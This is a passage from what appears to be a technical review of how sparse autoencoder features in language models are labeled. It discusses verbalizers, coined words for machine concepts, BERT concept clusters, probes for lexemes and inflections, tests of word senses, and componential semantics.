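In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) applied a verbalizer trained on whole activation vectors to the single directions of SAE features in Gemma 3 27B. There was no obvious reason for this to work, but it produced "passable explanations for some SAE features". They stress that the test was unscientific and that they don't know why it sometimes works.

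Lin and Chanin see three advantages in the verbalizer. It is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and it needs no decisions about which passages to show. It also might pick up different things, because it isn't answering the question "what do these snippets have in common?" When they ran the process backward, giving existing labels to the reconstructor, the resulting vectors were almost always far from the features' real directions. They suspect a mistake in their approach, so this isn't much evidence against the labels.

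Other groups have trained verbalizers on features specifically. Pepper and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train only a small adapter in front of it. In its simplest form, the adapter turns a feature's direction $h$ into

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$ is a vector. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that makes 4,097 numbers to learn. The result takes the place of a token in a prompt that asks what the token means, and the model answers in English. The training data are feature directions paired with existing automatic labels.

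The labels that come out can be better than the ones that went in. Pepper and colleagues tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with features that the adapter had not seen. They had a model write texts to fit each label and counted how many activated the feature. They also ran the detection test and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Source of the labels | Texts that activate the feature (%) | Detection (F1) |
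|---|---|---|
| Adapter with a few extra parameters | 69.7 | 0.747 |
| Simplest adapter | 66.8 | 0.760 |
| Automatic label plus five paraphrases | 60.4 | 0.701 |
| Automatic label alone | 50.0 | 0.673 |
| Same model without an adapter | 48.1 | 0.538 |

The headline comparison of 70 with 50 percent is a little generous to the adapter, which got six attempts at each label and kept the best one. The paraphrases were given the same advantage, so the fairer comparison is 69.7 with 60.4, a gap about half as large. On a smaller Llama model, the best adapter only tied with the automatic labels on detection.

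Pepper and colleagues compare the improvement to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than any single point. This works for random errors, but if automatic labels tend to be too broad across thousands of features, the adapter would presumably learn to write overly broad labels too.

About 85 percent of the improvement in the training loss comes from the vector $b$, which is the same for every feature. It seems to hold the general style of a label, while the feature's direction supplies the meaning. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, it produced accurate labels in capitals. An adapter trained on semantic regexes might well produce them too, and verbalizers would then help the formal language as much as they help prose. The case for prose would then have to depend on what prose can express.

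In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer and train the later layers to produce the feature's label. They trained on up to 48,000 labels from Neuronpedia, after filtering out weak ones, and measured how often a judge model found that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. For Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, agreement was 52 percent on features of the same quality as the training set and 56 percent on a stricter selection, compared with below 3 percent without training. Training on just 1,500 examples gave 36 percent agreement on features of the same quality as the training set. Agreement was lower for features from later layers, at about 25 percent for layer 53.

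Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with Neuronpedia's labels doesn't establish accuracy, because those labels are themselves guesses from example texts. Where the two disagree, the verbalizer's label is sometimes better. For one feature, the most active token in every example text is *forever*. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the verbalizer labels it "forever". For another, the top token is always *lively*. Neuronpedia's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres", while the verbalizer's, "lively atmosphere", at least contains the word. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that prose labels are vague partly because they come from asking a model to summarize passages.

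Meng and colleagues also added two directions at once. Combining the features for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and combining those for love and coffee gave "love of coffee". Such combinations are easy to express in English because its words already combine. Advocates of new words make the same point about the words they propose.

### New words for machine concepts

All of this assumes that a model's concepts can somehow be expressed in English. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think this assumption is the source of the problem. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that look shared would probably differ on close inspection.

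Their clearest evidence comes from games. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general concept people had no name for. In chess, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn machine concepts that are foreign to them. It is less clear whether this applies to language models, since they learn from text that people wrote, while AlphaZero learned by playing itself.

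The argument most relevant to labels is that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of reviews fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues agree that this is not a bad label at first glance. But the familiar word encourages researchers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, and to stop investigating. They would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that the model's concept overlaps with the human one and probably differs from it in systematic ways.

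If the GPT-2 color feature had the label $\text{color}_M$, researchers might wonder whether it responds the same way to every use of *white*. But the subscript doesn't specify what to check, and they would probably stop noticing it after seeing it on a hundred labels.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that we already have all the words we need, because a longer description can always stand in for a missing word. They largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and talk with. Without the word *house*, we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form *houseboat* or *courthouse*. Their claim is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because they concede that English can describe machine concepts.

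On that reading, the dispute with the advocates of prose is partly about the length of labels. A new word is useful if people use it often, as they do with *house*. Most features in a dictionary of 24,576 will never come up in conversation, and each already has a unique name, its index number, which hasn't made anyone understand it better. Hewitt and colleagues seem to recognize this. They say that successful words are neither too precise nor too general, and they doubt that a complete map of a model's features would explain the model, because a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not explained the worm. Their argument supports coining a few dozen words for important concepts much better than coining one for every feature.

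### Teaching a model a new word

To show that the idea is practical, Hewitt and colleagues add a word $w$ to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding $E_w$, the vector that represents the word when it enters the model. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the new word, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

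The loss is lower when the model favors the preferred response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent. Three experiments used Gemma models.

In one case, the new word replaced *ensure* in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The unmodified model never met the length requirement on the test prompts. With the new word, the model met it much more often.

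Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the model nearly always gave 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 percent chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would reach 69 percent after ten guesses. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied.

These two words convey a human concept to a machine. Labeling features requires conveying a machine's concept to humans, and only the remaining experiment attempts this. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely $\text{good}_M$", they got an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not $\text{good}_M$", the model refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the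 answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the new word seems to have captured something real about Gemma's scoring. It also worked with *not* and *extremely*, although the training data had no negated examples. The effect on the scores was modest. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 for the "extremely good" prompt and 3.2 for the "extremely not good" prompt.

To understand the coined word in this experiment, Hewitt and colleagues read the answers and described them in English, as effusive and rich in language. A new word may help an investigator stay open-minded, but eventually someone has to explain it in words that other people know. So coined words and prose labels are less opposed than they seem. The techniques are also similar. Pepper and colleagues put a feature's direction where a word's embedding would go and ask the model what the word means, in effect treating every feature as a new word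 that needs a definition.

### Categories found in BERT

Researchers can also look for categories in the model before naming anything. In the best-known attempt, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied a model that Google released in 2018. They objected that probing studies find only the categories researchers bring with them and miss anything else the model has learned.

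One study ran 250,000 sentences of news text through BERT and kept the activation vectors of about 210,000 words. It left out function words such as *the*, and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. It then grouped the vectors from each layer by similarity, without using any linguistic categories. It started with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union had the least internal spread, until 1,000 clusters remained.

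To see how the clusters relate to existing schemes, they counted a match if at least 90 percent of a cluster's tokens belonged to the same category. These are the results for the last layer:

| Scheme | Example of a category | Matching clusters (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Cardinal number | 297 |
| Casing | Capitalized word | 229 |
| Semantic tags | Month of the year | 96 |
| CCG categories | How a word combines with its neighbors | 87 |
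| Chunks | Part of a noun phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | Noun for a food | 39 |
| Position | First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Letter sequences | Words that share a string of letters | 20 |
| LIWC | Words about emotion | 15 |
| Suffixes | Words that end in *-est* | 5 |

LIWC is a set of word lists that psychologists use to analyze texts. The rows can't be added up because one cluster can match several schemes. For example, a group of surnames might match both "proper noun" and "capitalized". When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30 to 50 percent.

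Taken at face value, the table suggests that WordNet is a poor source of labels for a model's categories, since it matched only 3.9 percent of the clusters. Many clusters that matched nothing still made sense to people. Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and found 243 (87 percent) meaningful. They wrote 174 different labels. Some of the groups cut across standard categories or divide them more finely. For example, BERT separates decimal numbers that are percentages from those that are sums of money, though both get the same part-of-speech tag. It also splits animals into land, sea and flying animals. One cluster puts *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* together with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. A linguist would be unlikely to list this association as a category to test, but someone worried about bias in the model would want to know about it.

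The remaining 36 clusters made no sense to the annotators. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may have grouped these words by some relation that people can't grasp. If so, the clusters would be good candidates for Hewitt and colleagues' new words. But they may exist only because the procedure has to assign every word to a cluster.

### How much the mismatch proves

The threshold is strict. A cluster in which 89 percent of the words are singular nouns doesn't count as a match. Another cluster contains verbs in several forms and fails only because the scheme tags each form separately. But strictness can't fully explain the low match rate. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) used an even stricter threshold of 95 percent. After they trained BERT further to tag parts of speech, close to 84 percent of the clusters in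 some layers matched a tag, compared with at most 23 percent before. So the test can detect when a model organizes words by part of speech, and ordinary BERT does so only partly.

The schemes are also hard to compare. The part-of-speech scheme has 44 tags and the CCG scheme has 1,272, and broad categories are easier to match, as the jump to 50 percent shows. A scheme with the single category "word" would match every cluster. Dalvi and colleagues also assigned the part-of-speech tags with a classifier built on BERT, which took the sentence into account and may have favored groupings that BERT already makes. For WordNet, they looked words up, so a word with several senses got the same categories in every context.

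The WordNet categories that Dalvi and colleagues mention are nouns for food, plants and people. These look like the two dozen or so broad groups into which WordNet's editors sort all nouns, rather than its synonym sets or its chains of hypernyms. If so, the 3.9 percent figure for WordNet is weak evidence about whether BERT represents hyponymy. The figure also depends on where the broad groups divide. One cluster of food and plant words counts as unmatched because WordNet has separate groups for the two, although the cluster makes sense because many plants are food. WordNet also has few entries for the athletes, actors and sports teams that fill many of the clusters from news text.

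The last layer may be the wrong place to look as well. WordNet and LIWC matched best in the embedding layer and the layers just above it, where clusters group words for family relations or directions in space, and the matches declined after the middle of the network. Boggust and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2 and Gemma, where labels with semantic fields became more common in later layers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Boggust and colleagues' field unit also covers topics and names, but they show that the trend across layers depends on what counts as a category of meaning.

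The general pattern has held up on a few other models, all from 2019 or 2020. Dalvi and colleagues repeated the comparison on RoBERTa and XLNet, and again found shallow features of spelling in the lower layers and grammatical categories in the middle and higher ones. Durrani and colleagues formed 600 clusters per layer in BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT. Over all layers, 18 to 21 percent of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23 to 27 percent matched a semantic tag. In the earlier study of BERT's last layer, parts of speech had done three times as well as semantic tags. The ranking of the schemes therefore seems to depend on the text, the layers and the number of clusters. Durrani and colleagues didn't test WordNet. Current models are quite different from all of these, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

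Another difficulty is that the annotators' labels came only partly from the model. Dalvi and colleagues organized the labeling scheme under headings such as semantics, parts of speech, lexical properties and syntax. They defined a meaningful cluster as one whose words are similar in meaning, syntax or form, so an annotator who saw another kind of pattern had no clear way to record it. They also told annotators to consider semantics first and syntax second. Of the 174 labels, 152 are semantic and one is syntactic, which may reflect the instructions as much as it reflects BERT.

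Clusters also differ from SAE features because clustering puts each occurrence of a word into exactly one group, whereas many features can be active on the same token. A surname at the start of a sentence about German soccer has to go into a single cluster, and the annotators gave such clusters several labels to cover everything the words had in common. An SAE could represent the capital letter, the nationality and the sport with separate features, and some of those might match a linguist's category even though the cluster doesn't.

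The annotators' labels for BERT's own categories include "sea related", "baby related", "wine related", "weather" and "fashion". These are semantic fields in the loose modern sense, though the annotators did not use the term. Many of the other labels, such as those for actors, ice hockey and German place names, could serve as field units unchanged. The BERT study is therefore much stronger evidence against WordNet's particular list of categories than against the looser fields that Boggust and colleagues use.

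## Whether models group word forms by lexeme and by sense

A dictionary headword stands for a lexeme, and its entry lists the lexeme's senses. A feature label could name either a lexeme or a sense, although semantic regexes have a unit only for the lexeme. Lexeme labels would suit a model that groups *walk*, *walks* and *walked* together, and sense labels would suit one that separates *ball* the dance from *ball* the toy. So far, there is better evidence that models group words by grammatical ending than by lexeme, and SAE features separate senses only some of the time.

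### Probing for lexemes and inflections

Li and Subramani trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They ran whole sentences through each model and took a word's activation vector at every layer, using the last token if the word had several. Some probes predicted the word's lexeme (WALK for *walked*) and others its inflection (past tense). For each task, they trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network with a hidden layer.

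Inflection was easy to read in English at every depth, with accuracy mostly between 0.9 and 1.0. Lexeme accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell in later layers. These are the linear results for GPT-2 Small:

| Depth in the model | Lexeme accuracy | Lexeme selectivity | Inflection accuracy | Inflection selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.840 | 0.100 | 0.939 | 0.347 |
| 25% | 0.737 | 0.171 | 0.948 | 0.576 |
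| 50% | 0.671 | 0.152 | 0.971 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.618 | 0.134 | 0.956 | 0.558 |
| 100% | 0.530 | 0.121 | 0.909 | 0.547 |

The probe's accuracy of 0.840 is weak evidence that the early layers represent lexemes, because its selectivity is low. The probe also scored about 0.740 on the control task, where *walk* and *walked* usually have different random labels. Most of its success on real lexemes could therefore be memorization, which would work even if the model stored *walk* and *walked* as unrelated words. In the more extreme case of Pythia-6.9B, the earliest activations gave a lexeme accuracy of 0.980 but a selectivity of -0.002. The probe therefore learned random classes as easily as real ones.

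Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as close to zero at every depth, but the values in their detailed results are slightly higher. Beyond the earliest layer, most English linear probes have a lexeme selectivity between 0.10 and 0.18, and some Russian ones reach 0.22. Inflection selectivity is still much higher, typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

The low figures also partly reflect the data. The Chinese texts contain 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so nearly every lexeme has a single form, and identifying the lexeme amounts to memorizing a random class. Selectivity there has to be about zero for any model. English has only about 1.5 forms per lexeme in this data, which leaves limited room for a difference. But Turkish has about three, and its linear selectivity is still near zero in the Qwen models, so a shortage of forms can't fully explain the low figures.

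A more direct test would train the probe on *walk* and *walks* and then check whether it can identify the lexeme of *walked*, a form it had never seen, so that memorized answers wouldn't help.

The fall in lexeme accuracy is also hard to interpret. The English data has 7,848 lexemes but only eight inflection categories, and the probes made most of their mistakes on rare words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the difficulty of the task could explain part of the gap. The inflection task may also be easier because its categories overlap with parts of speech. "Singular" applies to nouns and "positive" to adjectives such as *big*, so a probe that recognized only parts of speech would get many answers right.

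In the detailed results, linear probes for Turkish end between 0.61 and 0.80, and only the nonlinear ones end as low as 0.23 to 0.44. These results don't support the claim that Turkish shows the steepest fall, from 0.95 to 0.25 with a linear probe. Turkish also has the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words, and many rare forms. I would not base a claim about Turkish, or about languages with rich inflection, on the reported drop to 0.25.

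Li and Subramani also probed earlier versions of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. As training went on, the probes became less accurate at identifying lexemes, but lexeme selectivity rose, meaning that less of their accuracy came from memorizing forms.

### How models put words together from pieces

A model can't group the forms of a word until it represents the word as a unit. GPT-2's tokenizer splits about 42 percent of the words in Li and Subramani's English data, and the pieces often mean nothing. Llama 2's tokenizer splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*.

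In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the tokens just before a given token from its activation vector. At the last token of a word split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, as if a representation of the whole word had overwritten those of its pieces. The same happened with names such as *Star Wars*. They used the drop to list Llama 2's implicit vocabulary and recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles. About 45 percent of these were split words or names, but the method missed more than 98 percent of the split words in the articles.

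Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token comes to represent the whole word. They took words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token, such as *cats*, and split them into pieces, such as *ca* and *ts*. In more than 80 percent of cases, by layer 15 the vector at the last piece was closer to the model's input vector for the original word than to any other input vector.

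For words that are always split into several tokens, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. The model produced the right word 64 percent of the time when the vector came from the best layer. For about 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word, so what they call the model's inner lexicon seems to have gaps.

This is good evidence that the model recovers whole words, but it recovers forms like *cats* rather than lexemes like CAT. Neither study tested whether *cat* and *cats* share anything. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues split words like *eating* into *eat* and *ing*, then removed the MLP updates that matched the full word. Recovery fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect. That would make sense if the model retrieves *eating* as a unit,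 though the unit could still be linked to *eat*.

Splitting a word at its grammatical ending doesn't necessarily help the model either. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compares two ways to split *advanced*. Llama 2 handles *ad* plus *vanced* well, predicting continuations such as *technology*. Given *advance* plus *d*, which is much closer to a linguist's analysis, it predicts *raft* and *iet*, apparently because it treats the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. This is one example, and the split is artificial, but it counts somewhat against the idea that models build words from a lexeme and an ending.

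Busigin and Pinter also question how far the comparison with a lexicon goes. They copied activations between words that the model had assembled successfully and words that it hadn't. In Llama 2, attention in the second layer brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. When they gradually scaled up the MLP's output from zero, the whole-word representation improved smoothly. They would have expected a sudden jump if the MLP were looking up a stored entry. The model may therefore have no list of headwords for a label to refer to.

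### Features for plurals and endings

No one yet seems to have tested directly whether SAE features are shared across the forms of a lexeme. Individual examples are mixed. The feature for journalists who *covered* a story also responds to *covering*, while GPT-2 has separate early features that promote *color*, *colors* and *Color*.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a single token is enough to activate 76 percent of the features in one SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. This result is consistent with features for exact strings, but also with features for lexemes, because *walk* on its own would activate a feature for the lexeme WALK.

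The evidence for features that follow inflection is better, since it includes experiments on the model's behavior. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and looked for the features behind agreement between subjects and verbs. After "the men in the park", for example, the model should give *are* a higher probability than *is*. When they removed the "plural noun" features from the subject, the model switched to singular verbs, and when they added the features to a singular subject, it switched to plural verbs. They got similar results with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

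Features for singular nouns had less influence on the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular mostly as the absence of a mark. Linguistics has a term for such a contrast, "privative", but labeling the features with matching "singular" and "plural" categories would suggest a symmetry that the model lacks. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features that activated on plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature could not reveal this.

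Other grammatical categories don't correspond so neatly to single features. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) reliably recovered parts of speech from SAE features, and memorized words didn't explain the result. But each part of speech depended on a small group of features rather than a single one, so labeling one feature in the group "noun" would probably claim too much.

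Automatic labels can also blur the line between inflection and word formation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) includes a feature whose label mentions Russian endings for case, number, gender and tense, along with endings that form new words. Either the feature responds to both kinds of ending and so doesn't separate lexemes, or the explainer that wrote the label failed to distinguish them.

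These results suggest that the grammar of semantic regexes lacks a useful unit. It has one for a single word in all its forms but none for a single inflection across all words, although the evidence for the second pattern is stronger. An explainer could write `[:field plural noun:]`, but that would use a unit meant for related meanings to describe an inflection. Lexeme units make up a smaller share of the labels for deeper features, which is consistent with the probing results, but neither finding shows that the model stops using lexemes.

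### Testing SAE features with ambiguous words

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences that share a word to test whether SAE features separate senses. In one pair, astronauts walk in outer *space* and someone has a *space* between his teeth, so the meanings differ. In another, one sentence describes a *space* cleared in the jungle and the other describes the *space* between the teeth, which the dataset counts as the same meaning. The word's meaning differs in half of the 1,112 pairs, and every test word is a single token in GPT-2.

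For each sentence, they found the SAE feature that was most active on the test word. An ideal SAE would have the same top feature in both sentences of a pair when the word's meaning is the same, and different top features when the meaning differs. Accuracy is the share of pairs that follow this rule, and guessing would give 50 percent. Their own SAEs for layer 4 of GPT-2 Small scored between 60 and 67 percent. Accuracy rose with dictionary size until the dictionary was 64 times the size of the activation vector, then leveled off.

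They also tested three SAEs that other researchers had published:

| Model | Same top feature when the meaning is the same (%) | Same top feature when the meaning differs (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94 | 62 | 66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72 | 68 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 70 | 52 |

Even in GPT-2, most pairs with different meanings share a top feature. In the other two models, a change in meaning makes almost no difference. By this test, the top feature usually depends more on the word than on its sense.

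The SAE may still represent the sense, because a token can activate many features. The strongest might represent the string *space* while a weaker one represents astronomy. Minegishi and colleagues recognize this limitation and suggest comparing the whole pattern of active features. Such a test could give a much better result, but it would also show that no single feature represents the sense.

The examples in their paper show that a feature can seem to track a word's sense when it may only be tracking its spelling. The features for *space* seem to track meaning. The one for outer space promotes *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*, and the one for the gap between teeth promotes *Layout* and *vacated*. But the feature for *ball* in the sense of a dance promotes *oons*, *istics* and *park*. Minegishi and colleagues connect *park* with a social gathering, though these tokens look more like the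 ends of *balloons*, *ballistics* and *ballpark*.

### Layers, attention and reconstruction

Minegishi and colleagues found that, from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 onward, words with different meanings were more likely to have different top features. SAEs trained on attention output also separated different meanings more often than those trained on MLP output or the residual stream. Attention plausibly helps because it brings in the surrounding words that show which meaning is intended.

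But this measure, called specificity, covers only pairs in which the word has different meanings. An SAE whose features were active at random would score almost 100 percent, since its top feature would nearly always change. Minegishi and colleagues point this out and recommend using accuracy or F1 as well. The attention SAEs had a lower F1 than the others, so their top features may vary more from sentence to sentence, whatever the word means. For most dictionary sizes, overall accuracy was no higher at layer 6 than at layer 4.

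Researchers developed SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, or that use thresholds, to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but these designs scored lower than the older ReLU design on the sense test in layer 4. The ReLU design had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 to 0.67 for the threshold versions and 0.62 to 0.66 for the top-$k$ versions. An SAE that always had the same top feature for a word would get 0.67 without distinguishing any senses. One of the threshold versions came very close to this, keeping the same top feature in more than 99 percent of the pairs with the same meaning. Only half of the pairs that shared a top feature had the same meaning, which is what chance would give.

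So better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better separation of senses. The ranking of the designs is less certain, because most of these SAEs had hundreds of active features per token, whereas a few dozen is more typical. Minegishi and colleagues also trained them, by default, on the same collection of sentences the test was drawn from. SAEs trained on general text identified more of the same-meaning pairs but were less precise.

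Levinson later tried to make SAEs split such mixed features. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the first one's feature directions from a limited set of shared parts. If $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $\hat{d}_i$ is the second SAE's approximation of it, the penalty for that feature is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

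where $\sigma$ sets how close the approximation must be to count. The penalty is near 1 when the direction is easy to rebuild from shared parts and near 0 when it isn't. Adding the average penalty to the first SAE's loss pushes it toward features that don't break down so easily.

In GPT-2 Large, an ordinary SAE had one feature for *too* in both "it was too hot" and "me too", while the SAE with the penalty had a separate feature for each use. The SAE with the penalty also had three features for *let*, covering suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of subject ("Let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with the penalty separated the *cookies* people eat from the ones on websites. The penalty increased reconstruction error in GPT-2 by 9.3 percent, which again suggests that there can be a trade-off between reconstruction and separating senses.

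The split features were not always easier to label. On a fuzzing test scored from -1 to 1, the combined feature for *too* got 0.73, while the separate ones got 0.68 and 0.17. Across the whole SAE dictionary, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6 percent of matched features improved. The new features also may not correspond to dictionary senses. According to Levinson, the one for excess responds mainly where there is regret or a bad outcome, which is narrower than any sense a dictionary would list for *too*. The two uses of *too* also differ in grammar and position as well as meaning, so the SAE may have separated them by grammar or position.

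### Lexicographers' doubts about senses

All these tests assume that someone can say when two uses of a word have the same meaning. Some lexicographers doubt that there is a general way to decide this. One of them, the computational linguist Adam Kilgarriff, argued in *I Don't Believe in Word Senses* (1997) that the basic facts are the uses of a word in a corpus, a large collection of texts. A lexicographer sorts these uses into groups and calls each group a sense. How finely to sort them depends on the dictionary's purpose, and Kilgarriff argued that words have no senses independent of a purpose.

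*Red* hair, for example, is closer to orange than *red* paint is. A learner's dictionary might reasonably give *red* a separate sense for hair, because a learner could otherwise picture the wrong color. A pocket dictionary might omit that sense to save space, and both dictionaries would still describe English correctly.

Patrick Hanks, another British lexicographer, went further in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000). He proposed that a word outside any context has only a meaning potential, a set of components that different contexts bring out. A *bank* can be an institution, a building, a place for safekeeping and a group of staff. "The bank was demolished" brings out the building component, and "the bank raised its rates" brings out the institution. On this view, a list of numbered senses imposes sharp boundaries on meaning that varies more continuously.

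The usual reply is that senses can depend on a purpose without being arbitrary. The *bank* that holds money and the *bank* of a river are so unrelated that almost any dictionary will separate them. People also agree much more about broad senses than about fine ones. In the OntoNotes project, described in 2006, researchers merged WordNet's fine distinctions until annotators agreed about 90 percent of the time. Kilgarriff and Hanks could accept all of this. Their argument is strongest for related uses, such as the bank as a building and as an institution, which are far more common in everyday vocabulary than pairs like the two banks.

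Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset built from WordNet and other dictionaries. People who answered the same questions matched its labels only about 80 percent of the time. An SAE that scores 67 percent is therefore closer to human performance than the score alone suggests, and some of its errors may be defensible answers. The dataset counts a clearing in a jungle and a gap between teeth as the same sense of *space*, but another dictionary could easily separate them, and an SAE that did so would be marked wrong.

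### Whether one feature can stand for one sense

Kilgarriff's argument applies well to SAEs. An SAE also sorts the uses of words in a corpus, and its purpose is to rebuild a model's activity with few active features. An SAE with more features can make finer groups, much as an unabridged dictionary can print more senses than a pocket one. Levinson's ordinary SAE yields one sense of *let* for GPT-2 Large, and the modified one yields three, although the model is the same.

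A researcher can't use "one feature, one sense" as a standard for a good SAE without first choosing a list of senses. Unrelated meanings, like the financial and river meanings of *bank*, make the fairest test, because an SAE that never separates them has missed a distinction that nearly everyone accepts. When meanings are related, a mismatch between the SAE and WordNet gives little evidence about which of them has divided the senses wrongly.

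Hanks's account suggests instead that a word in context will activate several features and that its meaning will depend on the combination. This would fit the way an SAE rebuilds each vector from several directions, and it would explain why the top feature alone is a poor guide to the sense. If so, each feature's label should describe what that feature contributes, such as "buildings" or "finance". Labeling a feature "sense 2 of *bank*" would attribute to it a meaning that depends on several features.

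## Whether representations encode semantic fields, hyponymy and meaning components

If several features together make up a word's meaning in context, those features might be meaning components such as *male* or *adult*, and a label could name a component instead of a word or a sense. Components would also explain hyponymy, since *bird* would have every component of *animal* and some more. The word vectors of at least two language models have a geometry that looks like this. But much of that geometry could come simply from which words appear near each other in text, and the evidence that models represent the relation "is a kind of" itself is weaker.

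### Hyponyms as hypernyms with extra components

Let $C(w)$ be the components of a word and $Y(w)$ the set of things it applies to. Componential analysis then describes the hyponym *bird* and its hypernym *animal* like this:

$$C(\text{animal}) \subset C(\text{bird}), \qquad Y(\text{bird}) \subset Y(\text{animal})$$

A hyponym has all the meaning components of the more general word but applies to fewer things, because each extra component rules out some cases. *Woman* has the components human, adult and female, so every woman is an adult, but not every adult is a woman. The account also explains why hyponymy is transitive. *Crimson* has all the components of *red*, and *red* has all the components of *color*, so *crimson* is also a hyponym of *color*.

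The philosophers Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, gave the best-known version of the theory. Their main example is *bachelor*, which they split into four senses:

| Sense of *bachelor* | Markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried man | Human, male | Has never married |
| Knight | Human, male | Is young and serves under another knight |
| Graduate | Human | Has the lowest academic degree |
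| Seal | Animal, male | Is young and has no mate in the breeding season |

Markers are components of meaning that recur across the vocabulary, as *male* does in *man*, *boy* and *bull*. A distinguisher is the part of a sense that the markers don't cover. Katz and Fodor thought markers stood for "atomic concepts", and the philosopher Begley has traced how Katz kept comparing meanings to atoms and molecules throughout his career.

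It is hard to decide what counts as a marker. "The old bachelor finally died" can't be about the knight or the seal, because both are young. To explain this, Katz and Fodor moved *young* from the distinguishers to the markers. The linguist Dwight Bolinger (1965), in *The atomization of meaning*, objected that the same step can be repeated until no distinguisher is left. For instance, a sentence saying that someone became a bachelor last June must be about a degree, since nobody can become a person who has never married. So "never married" needs a marker as well, and the list of markers grows until it contains most of what people know about bachelors.

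Feature labels would have the same problem. A vocabulary of components needs a stopping point, and Bolinger's argument suggests that the language doesn't supply one. The size of an SAE's dictionary doesn't either, because researchers choose it.

*Bachelor* is also unusually easy to break into components. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, pointed out that it has an explicit definition ("man who has never been married") but that the great majority of general names do not. A lemon that stays green is still a lemon, and a tiger with three legs is still a tiger, so being yellow and having four legs can't be components of those words' meanings in the strict sense. Color words are also hard to break down. *Red* would mean color plus something else, but only its redness separates red from green, so the second component would be the word *red* again.

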